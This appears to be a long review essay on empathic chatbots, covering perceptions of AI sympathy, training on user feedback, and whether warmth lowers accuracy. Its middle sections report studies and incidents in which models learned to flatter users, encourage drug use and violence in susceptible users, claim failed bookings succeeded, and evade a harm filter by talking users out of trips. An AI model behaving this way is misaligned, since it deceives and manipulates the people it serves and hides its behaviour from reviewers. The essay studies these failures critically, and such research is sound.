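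Thirteen of the 15 systems that Hang and colleagues examined choose their replies from a prepared set instead of composing them. They can interpret a message to some degree, but they can't write a reply for one person's situation. If they still relieve depression, much of the benefit probably comes from the exercises or from having something to turn to, neither of which requires much emotional understanding. Modern language models may add to that benefit, but there are too few trials to say how much.

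### The same words under two labels

The evidence that AI is good at expressing sympathy is stronger, at least for short written replies. *The Kindness Machine*, by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 556 people read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences and compared replies written by AI and by people. The participants preferred the AI's replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies came from AI and even when the human writers were trained crisis responders. In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Ovsyannikova says that AI is good at picking up fine details. If so, some of what people rate as compassion is really accurate reading of the message.

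The raters in those experiments were third parties who had not lived through the experiences. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) also points out that the evidence for AI being better at empathy comes from replies to short emotional passages. A crisis responder also has to respond well twenty minutes into a call, which those replies don't test.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and read AI-written replies. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. This advantage shrank when participants suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human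 had used AI to help.

This is compatible with Ovsyannikova's second experiment, in which participants rated the AI's replies above human ones even when they knew which were the AI's. Those participants compared AI writing with human writing, whereas Rubin's judged AI writing labelled as either AI or human. People can rate a reply lower because an AI wrote it and still prefer it to a human's because it is better worded. A 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, finds both effects across the literature, and also that people tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait days or weeks.

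The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them, and less from those that showed understanding. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood their situation, but more doubtful when it says that it feels for them. The exchanges were brief, as Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes, so the penalty might shrink or grow over months of use.

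### Is expressed empathy worth having?

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how a machine's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether a machine can have empathy. People tire of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers, and do it more readily for members of their own group. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT's expressions of sympathy did not fade with repetition or favour one ethnic or religious group over another. People also confide more readily in a machine because they worry less about being judged. One of the four researchers, the psychologist Paul Bloom, had earlier written a book against relying on empathy as a moral guide, so the group was not predisposed to praise it.

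Inzlicht and colleagues say users must know they are talking to a machine, because hiding it would be "dishonest and manipulative". But people value sympathy less when they know it comes from a machine, a problem that Rubin's later results make more serious. The researchers also accept that unconditional empathy could encourage bad behaviour, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner. Their best defence is that people often have nobody else to turn to. As the psychologist Desmond Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, "I can text an AI at 2 a.m." Sympathy from an AI at that hour may be worth more than a friend's sympathy the following afternoon.

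Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, objects that empathy matters partly because it involves giving something up. A friend who sits up half the night with the tenant loses sleep and could have gone home, which shows that this particular tenant matters to them. A chatbot gives up nothing and would send much the same reply to anyone. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry builds on this by arguing that empathy serves to signal how close someone is to you and how committed they will be in future. The friend's late night suggests that they would help the tenant move if the eviction goes ahead. Perry's *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) reports experiments in which the effort people believed a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived.

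This would explain why merely suspecting that AI helped with a human message spoils it, since the reader can no longer be sure of the effort behind it. A machine's response may still have value. Someone who phones a crisis line can benefit from being understood by a stranger they will probably never speak to again, so people must want more from a listener than a promise of future commitment. Perry could answer that the volunteer still chose to be there. But the objection applies mostly to expressions of sharing and care, which is also where Rubin's participants rated the AI lower. It gives a developer a reason to cut "I'm heartbroken for you", but not to make the system worse at noticing that the tenant is frightened.

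Many designers want a chatbot to soothe unpleasant emotions and amplify pleasant ones. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) object to this in *Computer says "No"*, arguing that neither is neutral. Suppose your boss refuses someone a promotion because of their gender. Your anger helps you see that this is unjust and pushes you to complain. A chatbot that calms you down, which they call an "emotional pacifier", may make you more comfortable without doing anything about the injustice.

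Pleasant feelings can be mistaken too. A person might feel proud of a nephew's maths result when in fact the nephew cheated. An emotion can fail to fit the facts or rest on bad evidence. It can also be unwise to show, like anger at someone holding a gun, or objectionable in itself, like pleasure in another's pain. A good friend considers all this along with the person's character, and might encourage anger in someone who never stands up for themselves. A friend who misjudges is also responsible for the mistake. Curry and Cercas Curry argue that a chatbot can neither make these judgements nor be held responsible for them, and conclude that regulating emotions "has no place in conversational AI".

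Part of that argument is out of date, because they wrote in 2022 that conversational AI could not correctly identify emotions, and current models often can, at least in text. But identifying anger is much easier than judging whether it is justified, and tests of emotional intelligence don't show whether models can make that judgment. A more serious problem for their conclusion is that a chatbot affects people's feelings even when it doesn't try to. A brisk, procedural answer to a terrified person also affects how they feel, and in a suicidal crisis clinicians want the chatbot to calm the person down.

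A chatbot can respond to an emotion without trying to intensify or reduce it. It can acknowledge that the tenant is angry about the boiler, ask what happened, and help find out whether the landlord broke the law. If the anger is justified, the tenant can then act on it usefully, and if not, the facts may lessen it. This answers most of the objection. It wouldn't satisfy the kind of developer Curry and Cercas Curry have in mind, who wants users to leave every conversation in a better mood. To match the friend's tailored judgement, a chatbot would have to infer and remember far more about the user than most chatbots can, which would reduce the user's privacy.

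### Telling recognition from sympathy

One existing test measures recognition separately from the ability to offer kind words. The subject reads 24 scenarios and judges how suitable various replies to a suicidal person would be, without writing any. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, gives the results for three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to those of suicide experts than trained mental health professionals' usually are, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as untrained school staff. All three models rated the replies as more suitable than the experts did.

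DistressBench scores identification and compassion separately, so it could find models that were warm but ineffective. It is worse at detecting models that are effective but not warm. Clinicians agreed about identification 75.1% of the time, less than for any other item on the checklist, because they had no settled view on whether a reply must name the distress or can show through its content that the system noticed it. A system that shortens the tenant's letter without mentioning the distress might get no credit for having understood it.

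Rubin's design keeps the words of a reply the same, along with whatever understanding they contain, and changes only the supposed author. It can therefore show that sympathy loses value when it comes from a machine, but not what a reply would lose if the machine kept the understanding and left out the sympathy.

A trial could answer that by comparing four versions of one model. Two would adapt their help to the feelings they infer, and two would not. In each pair, one would express sympathy and the other would not. Researchers would check whether the tenants sent their letters in time and how well they were sleeping a week later. None of the therapy trials above did this. Other researchers have varied a model's warmth to study factual errors and attachment, but this trial should measure whether the person's problem got smaller.

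## What happens when people's reactions become the training signal?

It takes weeks to find out whether someone's problem has improved. Their reaction to a chatbot's reply arrives within seconds, costs the developer nothing, and is usually somewhat related to the reply's quality. Developers therefore have a reason to train on reactions such as thumbs-up clicks, cheerful answers and longer conversations. But this teaches the system to get those reactions rather than to help with the problem, and that would be true even if it inferred everyone's feelings correctly.

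### Learning norms from approval

The most ambitious version of this idea is that machines could learn right from wrong from people's reactions. Nobody has written down a complete list of human values, but children learn how to behave without one. They respond to a smile or a frown long before they can discuss a rule, and one school of moral psychology holds that adults also judge mostly by feeling and find their reasons afterwards. Under a similar proposal for machines, called AI socialisation, a robot or assistant would read approval and disapproval from people's faces, voices and posture, and would count expected disapproval against an action when choosing what to do. It would have to give disapproval weight as well as recognise it, because a machine that only read people well could exploit them, as a fraudster exploits lonely people.

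The proposal has serious caveats. A machine that conforms will pick up the values of the people around it, however cruel or foolish they are. One angry user could have far too much influence over it, and people who show their feelings loudly would count for more than quiet ones. The suggested correction is for the machine to also imagine how the wider society would react, and to give that more weight than the reaction of the person in the room. Some limits, such as a ban on killing, would have to be in place from the start, because a robot strong enough to flip a car can't be left to learn non-violence by trial and error.

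The machine might also find easy ways to avoid disapproval, such as keeping away from people, fishing for praise or silencing its critics. According to the proposal, a properly socialised machine would expect people to disapprove of those tricks too. That works only if the machine has already learned to expect this disapproval. Because it learns from reactions, people would first have to notice the tricks.

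### A cheerful chatbot and a nervous car

In one simpler version of this, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on how people responded to them in conversation, as described in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. The team, which included Rosalind Picard, put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. They scored the replies by several signals, including the sentiment of what the user wrote next, how many words the user typed, how long the conversation lasted, and laughter, which they measured by counting "ha"s. They trained new chatbots to raise these scores, and 90 paid participants talked to these chatbots and rated them.

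The chatbot trained on users' sentiment did best, with an average rating of 15.4 out of 35, compared with 13.0 for one trained on explicit up and down votes. The margins of error overlap, but a difference is plausible because few users voted, while everyone typed something.

Some of the chatbots gamed their scores. One of the rewards was for asking questions, and a chatbot trained without any constraint to keep its English normal asked a question in every turn, made every reply as long as the program allowed, and produced lines such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers therefore penalised chatbots for drifting from the way they wrote before the training. The penalised chatbots stayed readable and became polite, supportive and cheerful, presumably because that had drawn happy replies. They drew more positive reactions than the same model had before this training, but participants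 did not rate the quality of their conversations any higher.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a bodily reaction instead. Four licensed drivers steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are frightened, blood moves away from their fingers and the pulse signal shrinks, and a neural network learned to predict this from the view through the windscreen. The researchers then trained a self-driving program on a combined reward,

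$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde{r},$$

where $r$ rewards the task (driving fast, for example), $\tilde{r}$ is higher the calmer a driver would probably be, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With a suitable balance, such as $\lambda = 0.25$, the program learned faster than it did from either reward alone. It also became careful about collisions sooner, because a driver's fear begins before the crash. It even outperformed a program that received a reward for keeping its distance from the walls. With too much weight on calm, the car stayed safe by hardly moving, since very little is frightening about a parked car.

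This signal had a protection that a chatbot's usually lacks. The network had learned from earlier recordings of drivers, so the car could not soothe those drivers or win them over. It could only look for situations that would have frightened them less. A chatbot trained on live reactions can also get better reactions by soothing people or winning them over.

### Improving the advice or changing the person

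A system scored on someone's reaction can raise its score by doing better work, or by changing the person so that they react better to the same work. Nothing in ordinary training distinguishes the two. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into mathematics. In the standard account of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, one fixed function scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring depend on the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change $\theta$. If people react in the moment, the total that the system learns to maximise is, in slightly simplified notation,

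$$R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_H, a_H).$$

At each step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is how the person scores it given their state $\theta_t$ at that step. $H$ is the number of steps the system plans for. The problem is that the system influences $\theta_t$, and therefore how the person scores it.

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot every week how to handle the dispute with the landlord, and scores the advice. Honest advice, which includes the weak points in the tenant's case, scores 5. Flattery, which assures the tenant of certain victory, scores −2 at first because the tenant finds it slimy. But after one week of flattery, the tenant permanently comes to hear honest advice as disloyalty and scores it only 1, while flattery scores 9. With these invented numbers, four weeks of honest advice earn 4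 × 5 = 20 and four weeks of flattery earn −2 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 25, so a training procedure that maximizes the total score would favor flattery.

| Whose standards score all four weeks | Honest advice | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's, as they are each week | 20 | 25 |
| The tenant's, as they were at the start | 20 | −8 |
| The tenant's, as they are at the end | 20 | 36 |

The flattering advice is equally useless in every row. By the end of the month the tenant sincerely prefers it, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Honest advice scores higher over two weeks, 10 to 7, but flattering advice scores higher over three, 16 to 15.

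Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two states of mind, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it (here, 9 compared with 5), a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The theorem assumes a system that maximises its reward perfectly. Real training is much less exact, so the theorem shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but not how far a particular model will go.

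In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who scores the first one at −100 and, once converted, every later one at +100. Converting him therefore gives a positive total score from the third step onwards. Most people would call that an outrage, but the same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and grows up to love playing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure alone may not determine which standard is right, so someone has to decide separately which kinds of influence are legitimate.

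### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn this kind of influence through ordinary training. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. It talked to users simulated by language models, which rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, let the new version talk to more users, and repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

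The researchers used four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they badly wanted to do and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed out of their sight. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In the third, users were only wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more generously, so the model learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

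Many people who confess a temptation would not thank a chatbot for encouraging it. So the researchers divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, whose background details suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group, who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did so in a version that never described those users as gullible. A careful system would need to notice unusual dependence to protect people, but this training led the model to use the same inference to choose targets. At the 2% rate, a reviewer who read a hundred random conversations would find only two bad ones on average.

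The study had no real users, and the researchers call the setup in the smoking example unrealistic. They also built in the assumption that some people reward harmful encouragement. They found that if such people exist, even in small numbers, a model trained on user feedback can learn to identify them. The assumption is modest, since people often like to hear that they are right and approve of things they later regret.

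The obvious precautions had mixed results. One was to have another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. Four versions of this filter often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by remarking on the weather in New York. In the therapy and political settings, the filter could recognise bad replies quite well, but the model still became harmful from training on the borderline ones that got through.

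The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, results on tests for sycophancy and toxic language often didn't change after the harmful training, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

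When the researchers gave the therapy model a private space to reason before replying, it almost always explained its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though they had not trained it to write such explanations. A model can therefore express sincere-sounding concern for the user, even in text the user never sees, and still give bad advice. The explanations don't show that the model had a plan, because written reasoning can differ from whatever produces a reply.

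### GPT-4o in April 2025

Five months after that study, a milder form of the problem reached real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

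OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including memory changes, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

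This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. Neither account compares the released model with one trained without the thumbs signal, and training for a warm style can also produce sycophancy. But the explanation fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a fault in its own training.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small group of users, who liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and usage, so it had the same flaw as the training, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in a trial too. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

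By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the figures look good.

Other developers have had similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a chatbot already in public use was repeatedly improved, reports on models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Their predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, so they looked like good rewards, but they failed when used directly in training. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the thumbs-up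 model learned to score flattery highly. Users seldom rewarded a clarifying question and instead rewarded the answer that followed, so the model scored long replies above questions. It also gave replies credit for a good mood that earlier messages had created.

The developers now use these predictions only as extra scores when choosing among candidate replies. That is probably sensible, though it still favours whatever the scores overrate. The bias against questions is also worrying, because a chatbot needs to ask questions to check a doubtful guess about what someone feels.

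### When influence counts as manipulation

A flattering chatbot, a lying booking assistant and a good therapist all change what people believe or feel. Such influence is manipulation if it bypasses people's judgement instead of informing it. The features that other definitions rely on can help us apply this test to a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

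A system has an incentive to change someone if the change would raise its reward in training. The system may never learn to act on that incentive, so the incentive alone does not prove manipulation. A system without the incentive may still manipulate people by imitating manipulative text it was trained on. Incentives matter mainly because developers can change them.

Intent is harder to identify in a machine. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as the product of reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they insist that finding intent in a system doesn't excuse its designers. One test is whether the system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. By that test, the booking assistant may have acted with intent, because it learned another way to avoid a thumbs-down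 when a filter blocked its lies. But it learned this during training, and the finished model may have done no planning.

Many definitions of manipulation centre on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good practical indicator but warns that relying on it can backfire. Flattery can work on people who know it is flattery, and a tactful friend may quietly avoid a painful subject without doing wrong.

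Harm seems the most natural requirement for manipulation, but establishing harm depends on knowing how the person would have fared otherwise, and people change anyway, often for the better. Some manipulation also appears to benefit its target, as when someone designs a form so that the wisest choice takes the least effort. A definition that required harm would exclude this case, however little the person's own judgement had to do with the result.

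The most useful test for manipulation by a chatbot is whether it gives people what they need to judge for themselves. The remark about New York's weather may be true, but it hides the important fact that the booking failed. Flattery doesn't help the tenant judge the strength of the case, and companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye fail the test too. A therapist who helps someone check a frightening belief against the evidence passes, even though this may change the person's feelings far more. A chatbot can be manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it.

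### Scoring as if the feelings had not changed

A filter has to recognise manipulation once it has appeared. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the reward for it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. The system receives no credit for results that it achieves by way of the delicate part. In simplified notation, instead of the usual reward $U(a, Z_a)$ for an action $a$, where $Z_a$ is the delicate state that follows from that action, the system maximises

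$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}),$$

where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the state that would have followed from some harmless default action $\bar{a}$. The action can still change people, but the score is calculated as if it hadn't.

In their smallest demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. Under the new objective, the agent scores each plan as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route, because it still responds to what has actually happened.

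In the tenant's case, this method would score every week's advice by the standards of someone who had never been flattered. Honest advice would score 20 and flattery −8, as in the second row of the table. The chatbot could still infer that the tenant was frightened on arrival and shorten its letter for that reason. The method restricts what the system optimises but not what it infers, so it is one of the more precise forms of partial understanding.

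The most obvious of its several drawbacks is that a system gets no credit for good changes either. If a user's distress counts as delicate, a therapy chatbot gets no credit for relieving it. A designer could treat distress as a legitimate target and only the user's opinion of the chatbot as delicate, but would then have to draw that line. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles. They protected users' tastes but not users' loyalty to the service, because they thought building loyalty through good service was fine. For a chatbot that people turn to when they are lonely, loyalty may be what most needs protecting.

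Removing a system's incentive to change users' tastes also doesn't stop it from changing them. In the same simulation, the new objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unplanned side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. A frightened person's mood is surely less stable, because almost any reply will shift it.

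Someone then has to work out what would have happened under the default action. Experiments can't show this beyond a single step without further assumptions, though a simulator can supply them. The best estimate comes from simulating how the person would have changed without the system's influence, so a developer might need a more detailed model of people's feelings to avoid exploiting them. The simpler alternative is to assume the person's state stays as it is now.

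Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a problem with holding a person's original standards fixed. In one example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot scored by his original standards would keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he was bound to question them later. Fixed standards also don't always prevent a system from influencing people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. A system scored by that original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

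### Asking people later

If first impressions mislead, a developer might ask people what they think after they have seen the consequences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Waiting should help with some failures. The traveller with no booking will find out by the time they reach the airport. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins attention at first but loses trust over the following weeks. A system that plans further ahead therefore has a reason to avoid it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning.

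If the system has changed the person's standards, waiting to ask for a rating makes the problem worse. By the final standards in the table, flattery beats honesty by 36 to 20, the widest margin in its favour. It would win even after a single conversation, by 9 to 5, if the chatbot asked for the rating after the flattery had taken effect. Carroll and colleagues call final judgement "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores what the person wanted beforehand. They imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. If it eases her worries about her health until she is happy eating fast food, she will give it an excellent review.

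Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve. So the result is only weak evidence that training on long-term rewards is safe.

A developer could instead aim for the judgement people would reach with good information and time to reflect. This comes closest to what most people mean by someone's real interests. But nobody can observe that judgement directly, so someone has to decide which version of the person counts as reflective, and that would most likely be the company that profits from the chatbot.

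Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a system may influence a person only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as having no system. This would forbid constant flattery of the tenant, because it scores −8 by the tenant's original standards, while giving no advice scores 0. In Bob's case, the rule forbids the system from doing anything. They compare eight possible objectives, including this one, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. They remain hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

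Some less elegant measures might do more good. A developer can have replies rated by people the model knows nothing about. Williams and colleagues point out that the model can then exploit only the weaknesses that raters share, but strangers can't tell what a particular tenant needed. A developer can also reward results that flattery doesn't change, such as whether the letter went out before the deadline. That takes longer than counting thumbs-up ratings, and it doesn't work for results that can't be checked, such as whether the tenant felt less alone that evening.

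## Does training a model to be warm make it less truthful?

In the best-known experiment on this question, researchers trained five models to be warmer, and the models then gave about seven more wrong answers per hundred. Later work suggests that some of these extra errors came from the retraining itself rather than the warmth, and that current models can acknowledge feelings without agreeing so much.

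Training on user ratings was one suspected cause of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But a developer can make a model warmer without rewarding it for winning users' approval, by fine-tuning it on examples of warm replies.

### Friendlier versions of the same answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer by expressing empathy, validating the user and using informal language. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts the same, and checked a sample of 50. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

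To measure warmth, the researchers calculated how much more probable a text was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". The models' scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data, so they tested the models at that point. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The test questions came from four standard collections covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound as if they came from a worried relative rather than an exam. The models answered in free text, GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of the marks.

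All five models became less accurate. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives examples. Most models will say that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". A warm model asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina might invite the user to explore an intriguing piece of history together.

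The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, and others described the user's relationship to the chatbot or how much was at stake. In half of the conditions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Each model answered the same questions with and without the wrong belief, so the researchers could separate errors caused by the belief from errors caused by not knowing the answer.

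### Seven points, twelve points or thirty

On questions with nothing added, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user deferred to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

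The study's abstract, however, gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The average on plain questions is below that range, so the range can only describe the larger gaps for particular models and kinds of question. In some conditions, Qwen-32b lost several times as much accuracy as GPT-4o. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which describes the worst case. The best short summary is that warmth adds about 7 errors per hundred plain questions and about 12 when the user is sad.

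Relative figures sound more dramatic. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test, and errors rose by an average of 60%. A model that goes from 5 errors per hundred to 10 has doubled its errors, but its error rate has risen by only 5 percentage points. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap, because it used a baseline of 6.8 points. The published version uses a baseline of 7.43 points and reports a 60% increase.

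### What the controls rule out

On standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The training had therefore not damaged the other four models' general knowledge, and they probably still had the right answer available in many cases where they failed to give it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, which might make the model more willing to say anything. But the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so this probably doesn't explain their errors.

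The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But length explains very little of the rise in errors, which was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This counts against the idea that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done the same harm. The comparison is imperfect because cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth, and the researchers had to train the cold version of GPT-4o more gently to keep it stable.

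Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm without fine-tuning them. Errors rose again, though by less and not as consistently. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for Llama-70b. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on fine-tuning.

### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

A cold style might itself improve accuracy, which would hide any damage from the fine-tuning. A better control would train on the original replies with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran that control on three small models with about 8 billion parameters each. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset with more conversations (15,870) and made three versions of it. One kept the replies unchanged, one made them all warm, and one fitted the tone to the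 subject.

They also built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, on topics including mathematics, medicine and emotional support. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, only emotional support was warm, while answers about mathematics were direct, medical answers were professional, and corrections of mistaken users were firm.

Three of their tests, on trivia, misconceptions and medicine, use the same question collections as the Oxford study. The figures below are the published scores averaged over these tests and the three models.

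| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.7% |
| Chat conversations, replies unchanged | 59.3% |
| Chat conversations, all replies warm | 59.8% |
| Chat conversations, tone fitted to the subject | 59.9% |
| Examples like the tests, all replies warm | 65.1% |
| Examples like the tests, tone fitted to the subject | 63.8% |

Training on the old ChatGPT conversations lowered test scores by about 6 points whatever the tone, while training on warm examples that resembled the tests barely lowered them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the drop is the mismatch between the training data and the tests. Training on the conversations makes a model less likely to give the short factual answers that the tests require.

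This is a serious challenge to the Oxford result but doesn't overturn it. Shi and colleagues used only small models, and the smallest Oxford model was the only one whose general knowledge got worse. They turned the misconceptions and medical questions into multiple choice, which leaves little room for a model to soften an answer. On trivia, where the models wrote their own answers, warm training lowered two models' scores by 4 points more than training on unchanged replies did, and lowered the third's by 9 points less. They also did not repeat the condition in which a user adds a wrong answer to the question, where the Oxford effect was among the largest. Repeating the Oxford tests on large models trained on unchanged replies would do much to settle the question.

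The same experiments provide better evidence against constant warmth. One test measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. In all six comparisons, the model whose tone fitted the subject was more honest than the uniformly warm one. On the second dataset, for example, Qwen scored 31% before either kind of training, 51% with a fitted tone and 22% with constant warmth. Warmth that doesn't fit the subject may reduce a model's honesty more than its factual knowledge.

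### Tone and agreement are different things

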